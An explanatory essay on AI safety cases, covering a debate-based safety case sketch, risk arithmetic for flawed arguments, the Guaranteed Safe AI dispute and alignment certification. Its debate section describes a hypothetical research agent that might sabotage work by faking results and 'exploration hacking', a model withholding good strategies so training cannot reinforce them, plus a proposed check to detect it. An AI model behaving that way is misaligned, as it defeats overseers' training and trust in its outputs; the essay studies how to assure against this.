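*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard notation with four main elements. A claim is a statement the developer has to defend. Evidence is information that supports a claim, such as a test result, a survey of experts or a proof. An argument explains why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, is enough to establish the claim. A defeater is a possible fact that would remove the support if true.

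Suppose a developer claims that a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. The evidence is that reviewers found no dangerous advice in 10,000 test conversations. The argument is that these conversations are a random sample of real use, so the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate. One defeater would be a report of several injured patients, which contradicts the claim. Another would be that the reviewers missed some dangerous replies, which undermines the evidence. A third would be that patients now ask different questions, which breaks the argument even if the reviewers were right about every conversation.

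The developer has to show what they did about each defeater or why it doesn't matter. Feakins and colleagues complain that people sometimes leave out the argument. One published template goes directly from evidence to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no explanation of why the evidence is enough.

### The theorem as one step

Suppose the developer updates the chatbot and has a theorem that J is at least L. To argue from the theorem that the new version is safe enough to release, the developer needs five claims.

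| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| If the assumptions hold, J is at least L | The proof | The proof contains an error |
| The assumptions hold for this system | Measurements from the training run | The sample missed the cases that break them |
| The system analysed is the one patients will use | Records of weights, software and settings | The released version stores its weights in fewer bits |
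| L is above the required level | The computed value, with every constant | The calculation left out a constant |
| J above that level means the chatbot is safe enough | An analysis of how it could harm patients | J is an average that hides a rare, severe harm |

The proof supports only the first claim. The second is often the hardest to support, because some assumptions concern things developers can't fully observe, such as how well a proxy correlates with the true reward or what happens in contexts that no sample includes.

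Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, worked out how doubts accumulate when every part of an argument has to be true. In their example, a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks with seven independent components, a reader would need to be 99.3% confident in each component to be 95% confident in the conclusion. For the chatbot's five claims, the figure is 99.0%. If the proof is certain, the confidence needed in each of the other four claims falls only slightly, to 98.7%.

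Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers can reach such high confidence, especially about future events. They tried using language models as a panel of experts to estimate the probabilities. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but the models could repeat the same mistake.

### What published safety cases rest on

The 2025 safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, was the first for frontier AI to use theory about training as its central evidence. Earlier sketches used test results to argue that a model lacked a dangerous ability or that safeguards would contain it.

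The sketch is about a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre and sends back papers. Its developers train it through debate. One copy of the model breaks an answer into smaller claims, another copy estimates how likely each claim is to be true, and a simulated human judge decides the last claim. The aim is a game in which honest answers earn the most reward.

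The safety case has four main claims:

- Training has brought both copies close to their best possible play.
- At that point, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
- Continued training keeps the error rate low after release.
- The agent can't do unacceptable damage at that error rate.

The safety case is meant to rely on proofs at two points. One proof would show that efficient models capable of near-best play exist. The other would show that near-best play gives almost the same answers as an ideal process that examines every possible argument and counterargument, which would take far too much computation to run.

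Buhl and colleagues' sketch has no strong evidence that training would find those models. They cite a result that the best strategies in a much simpler kind of game are easy to compute, and call this weak evidence. A model might also avoid trying a good strategy so that training doesn't reinforce it, which is called *exploration hacking*. They don't yet know how to rule this out. They also leave the evidence blank for the claims that exploration hacking is the main way training could go wrong and that small changes in the debaters' probability estimates won't change the final answer.

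Evidence for the other steps would come from experiments on human judgement, analysis of possible attacks and the design of the data centre. An average error rate also doesn't limit the errors in any single run. Over 100 runs of 1,000 actions each, a 1% error rate would allow one run to consist entirely of bad actions. The sketch relies on frequent retraining to keep the rate down within each run, and on resetting the data centre to prevent coordination between runs. Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument "is not strong with current techniques".

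*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026) presents a worked safety case that relies less on theory. It starts from Google DeepMind's case that a model lacked dangerous abilities, but relies mainly on control mechanisms and other safeguards. One defeater it lists is that two of the claims about ability depend on the same indirect test, so a flaw in that test would weaken both. Another open defeater is that employees who keep using AI agents may change their behaviour unforeseeably. The paper rates this as serious and says that more evidence can't resolve it.

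LawZero's case rests on a theorem, but nobody can yet calculate the two numbers in its bound for a real system. Neither that case nor the debate sketch is a finished argument for releasing a particular model.

### Allowing for a flawed argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for the risk that remains when a safety argument may be wrong:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed).

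Here "sound" means that the argument's assumptions and reasoning are correct, and the vertical bar means "given that". A safety report normally estimates only P(disaster | sound). In one of their examples, a report puts the risk at one in a billion. If the report has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 if it is flawed, the total risk is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the reported figure.

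Now suppose a theorem limits the risk from an AI system to one in a million if its assumptions hold. The developer is 95% confident that they hold, and the risk is 1% if they don't. The total is

0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005.

Almost all of this comes from the possibility that the assumptions are false.

| Change | Total risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.000501 |
| A stronger theorem limits the risk to one in a billion | 0.000500 |
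| Confidence in the assumptions rises from 95% to 99.5% | 0.000051 |
| A safeguard cuts the risk if they fail from 1% to 0.1% | 0.000051 |

The stronger theorem reduces the total by about 0.2%. Better evidence for the assumptions reduces it by about 90%, and so does a safeguard that works when the assumptions are false.

The theorem is still valuable in this example. If the risk without it was 1%, the theorem cut the risk by a factor of 20, to 0.05%. More generally, *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* points out that an argument someone trusts 99% can reduce their estimate of a risk by a factor of at most 100, however small the probability the argument gives.

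The reduction can also be much smaller. Suppose the risk without the theorem was 1%, but all of it came from the 5% of possibilities in which the assumptions are false. The risk in those cases is then 20%, and the total after the proof is still 1%. This could happen if the assumptions fail because the model is deceptive and the same deception causes the disaster. A developer therefore needs to ask what else would probably be true if the assumptions were false.

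#### How arguments fail

Ord and colleagues divide errors into those in the background theory, in the model of the particular situation and in the calculations. American scientists understood the underlying physics of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test but made an error in their model of the device. They predicted that it would release 4 to 8 megatons of energy, but it released 15 because the model left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied much of the energy.

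Another case involved RHIC, a particle accelerator in the United States. An analysis in its safety report put the risk of a collision producing matter that could destroy the Earth at less than two in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, so a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere. Five years after the machine started, two researchers found that the report had wrongly treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, since nobody would be here if it had been destroyed. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, but nobody could have known that when the machine was switched on.

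For a bound on an AI system, a calculation error might be a bug in the program that computes L. A modelling error might be treating test prompts as independent when many come from the same user. A computer can check every line of a proof, which makes mathematical errors very unlikely, but it does not check whether the assumptions are true.

Adding a separate argument helps more. If two arguments each have a 5% chance of being flawed, independently of each other, the chance that both are flawed is 0.25%. In the worked example, that would reduce the total risk to about 0.000026. If both arguments depend on the same reward model, one error could invalidate both, and the chance that both are flawed could stay close to 5%.

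### Design, explanation and assurance

Researchers can use a theorem to design a method, to explain why a method works, or to assure people that a particular system is safe. Only the last use requires a bound whose computed value is high enough to matter.

Mao and colleagues' CPPO is a good example of a proof guiding design. Their bound is vacuous, but it led them to limit early tokens more strictly than late ones, and their experiments supported that choice.

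A bound can help with explanation even when nobody knows its value. Jiang and colleagues bound the gradient error, and although the value of that bound is unknown for a large network, it implies that closing the ELBO's gap should make training more reliable. Their results on Countdown support this. An explanation has to predict effects like this correctly, which the older bounds tested by Nagarajan and Kolter failed to do.

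A vacuous bound isn't reason enough to dismiss a theorem, but it can't establish how safe a system is, even if every assumption holds. Evidence for the safety claim has to come from elsewhere, such as tests of the finished system, safeguards around it and monitoring after release, each of which has its own assumptions.

If worst-case bounds are nearly always pessimistic, a method with a vacuous guarantee may well be safer than a method with none. But that is a claim about how such methods tend to perform, so it needs a record of how similar methods turned out.

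Feakins and colleagues offer a better reason to mention the theorem in a safety case. They object that AI safety cases mostly defend a finished system by reporting that tests found no problem. In aerospace, they argue, a system is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, with testing as only one step. A developer could cite a design theorem, together with an experiment like the one on CPPO, as a reason for choosing a training method. This would support the claim that the developer took sensible steps to reduce a hazard, but not that the remaining risk is below a given level.

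### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want safety arguments to rely much more on proofs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that powerful AI systems come with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

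They mainly argue that tests can find failures but can't establish that none remain. They point out that ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

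They concede that the guarantee is only as good as the world model. In one of their examples, the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. A proof of safety over n steps then gives a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

that the system is safe in reality. If ε is one in 10,000 and the system takes 10,000 steps, this is only 37%. If ε is one in a million, it is 99%.

They also accept that it is hard to define "harmful advice" precisely, that people may be too complex to model both clearly and accurately, and that attackers have broken formally verified systems through their hardware. They reply that every approach to safety depends on assumptions that could be wrong, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because reviewers can then examine them. But some approaches assume less than others. A random audit of real conversations needs a fair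 sample and reliable reviewers, but it doesn't need a model of how a conversation leads to harm.

#### The critics' case

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, wrote the post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which singles out two critics as the most substantive. Andrew Dickson wrote about the limits of formal verification, and Zac Hatfield-Dodds gave a talk on the subject.

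The basic objection is that a proof applies to a mathematical description, and the world may not match it. When engineers formally verified software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, they could rule out certain design errors in the program but couldn't prove that the landing would succeed. By one estimate, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would leave the other 80%.

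The critics think the most serious AI threats are also the hardest to describe mathematically. For example, predicting whether a new virus would harm people might require a detailed simulation of the human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds calls the biology needed for such proofs "wildly past the state of the art".

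Supporters answer that a guarantee can use a simpler specification. Experts could approve a list of safe DNA sequences instead of deciding which ones are harmful, and engineers could prove that a DNA synthesis machine makes only sequences on the list. This theorem is much more realistic to prove, but a safety case would still need separate evidence that every sequence on the list is safe and that the machine in the laboratory matches the one in the proof.

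AI has become much better at proving theorems since 2024, which makes the verifier less of an obstacle. The critics largely expected this, and they mainly doubt the world model and the specification. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could build a model of human psychology that is certain to include every way an AI might manipulate people. The guarantee may be false if the model leaves out some reactions, but if it allows for too many, the verifier can't approve any conversation.

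The critics accept that formal verification is useful in narrower settings. Hatfield-Dodds is "broadly a fan" of using AI to write formally verified software, but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. Others expect proofs to make driverless cars safer, but not to guarantee that they never crash.

If a guarantee depends on assumptions about the world, the best use of runtime monitoring is to check whether those assumptions still hold. A critic in the same discussion overlooked this use when calling monitoring an excellent idea but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". Dalrymple and colleagues propose this kind of monitoring for driverless cars, with a simpler backup system that takes over when the car leaves the conditions covered by the model.

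#### Why prove theorems at all

In forum debates about alignment theorems, supporters say that a proof can cover future systems and situations that nobody can test yet. Sceptics prefer to build systems, observe failures and correct them, because they think reality tends to violate assumptions in unexpected ways. In one sceptic's example, a team proves that training will produce a safe system, but its equations treat training as a smooth process, when real training moves in small jumps. At a point where the path could go either way, one jump takes it in the wrong direction and training produces a dangerous system, even though the proof is correct.

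Supporters accept that researchers should start with simple theorems, use weak assumptions and test the results, and sceptics accept that proofs can guide intuition where direct observation is impossible. The two sides mainly disagree about whether developers of very powerful systems will have the chance to learn from failures. If the first serious failure could be irreversible, even a theorem with uncertain assumptions may be very valuable.

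One supporter suggests that a theorem is most useful when we are much more confident in its assumptions than we already were in the system's safety. This rule is sensible if the system is likely to be dangerous when the assumptions fail, but otherwise it is too strict. In the worked example, confidence in the assumptions is 95%, while confidence in safety without the theorem is 99%. The theorem still cuts the risk from 1% to 0.05%, because a failed assumption leads to disaster only 1% of the time.

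### The trilemma for certifying alignment

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no procedure for certifying alignment can have all three of these properties:

- **Soundness:** it never certifies a misaligned system.
- **Completeness:** it never rejects an aligned system.
- **Tractability:** its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the system.

Part of the argument comes from the theory of computation. Checking even simple properties of a neural network can be as hard as the hardest problems in NP, so no efficient procedure can always get the answer right unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. For systems that can carry out any computation, the problem has no general solution. Agarwal concedes that this stronger result doesn't strictly apply to today's language models, because they have limited memory and precision.

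The other part concerns limited evidence. A tractable procedure can try only a finite number of inputs, and an aligned system and a misaligned one might behave identically on all of them. In Agarwal's example, a program takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold. The program counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Programs with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so a tester who never tries an input there can't tell them apart.

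This example is weaker than it seems. A tester who knows the definition of alignment would distinguish the two programs by trying 0.05. A verifier that can read the program doesn't need to try any inputs, because it can look up the threshold. The argument is convincing for tests that observe only outputs, but not for every verifier. Interval bound propagation, for example, uses a network's weights to prove something about infinitely many inputs.

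The trilemma also rules out less than the title suggests. A safety case needs a sound certificate for only one system, which the developer can design to be easy to verify. It doesn't need a procedure that recognizes every aligned system, so rejecting some safe ones may be acceptable. Agarwal agrees that each pair of properties is achievable and that sound certificates are possible over a limited range of inputs. The remaining difficulty is to show that real inputs stay within that range, an assumption that needs evidence like any other.

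Agarwal rightly advises that a safety claim should specify which property it gives up, what the remaining guarantee covers and what it leaves out. Agarwal applies this to several published claims, including OpenAI's statement that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor to produce disallowed content. That figure came from a set of internal test prompts and does not limit how the model behaves on other prompts. None of the claims rests on a theorem about all inputs.

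### Checks that make a bound more informative

#### Compute it for the actual system

A developer should calculate the bound for the system they plan to release, with every constant included, and report it next to the level that safety requires. Laidlaw and colleagues did not publish the bound for each of their trained policies.

Agarwal calculated a bound for a small network with two inputs and 32 hidden units. The safety rule required an output of at least 0.5 throughout a square region. Interval bound propagation proved this for a box covering 49% of the region. For the whole region, it proved only that the output was at least 0.0002. The calculation showed exactly how far the guarantee reached, which the theorem alone could not.

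#### Bracket the true value

A low value of L can mean that the system is bad or that the bound is loose. To find out which, a developer can search the region for low outputs, since the output at any point is an upper limit on the true minimum. In Agarwal's experiment, a point with an output of 0.4 would show that the network breaks the rule. If the lowest output after a thorough search was 0.6, the bound of 0.0002 would probably be far too low. The developer could then divide the region into smaller boxes and bound each one separately, which is practical with only two inputs.

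The bracket for the certified CIFAR-10 classifier is less than one percentage point wide, which leaves little room for dispute. When a bracket is wide, the developer has reason to improve the bound or search harder before drawing a conclusion.

#### Try to refute the assumptions

A check on the assumptions is useful only if it would probably fail when they are false. Suppose the developer is initially 95% confident in the assumptions, and a check always passes when they hold. Passing the check raises that confidence to about 99.5% if the check would detect a false assumption nine times out of ten, but only to 95.5% if it would detect one in ten. In the worked example, the stronger check would cut the total risk by about 90%, and the weaker one by about 10%.

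Buhl and colleagues suggest a check of this kind for debate training. The developer freezes one debater and trains its opponent further. If the frozen debater's reward falls sharply, that debater may have been holding back good strategies. The check is weaker if the opponent is holding back too. To estimate how often the check works, researchers could train a model to avoid certain strategies and see whether the check detects the avoidance.

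One similar test is to measure the share of sampled answers that stay within a policy-improvement bound's limits. This can refute the assumption but not prove it.

Outside reviewers can help because developers may overlook flaws in their own reasoning. Barrett and colleagues recommend explicitly asking external reviewers to find defeaters. Ord and colleagues consider independent replication the most effective way to remove many kinds of error. A second team should ideally write its own code and collect its own data, since rerunning the original program would reproduce its bugs.

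#### Use cases where the answer is known

The developer can also apply the whole procedure to problems where the true objective is measurable, such as tasks in simulators or mathematics problems with known answers, and count how often J is below L. Buhl and colleagues propose comparing human judgements of debates with the truth in areas such as mathematics, but warn that people who judge mathematical debates well may judge other debates badly.

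A record of this kind provides data for estimating the probability in Ord and colleagues' formula. If the bound held in all 60 independent cases, the 3/n rule gives a 95% upper limit of 5% on how often the procedure fails. Lowering that limit to 0.5% would take 600 cases without a failure. The limit applies to a new system only if that system resembles the ones in the record, so a limit based on simulated robots may not apply to a language model that can recognize a test.
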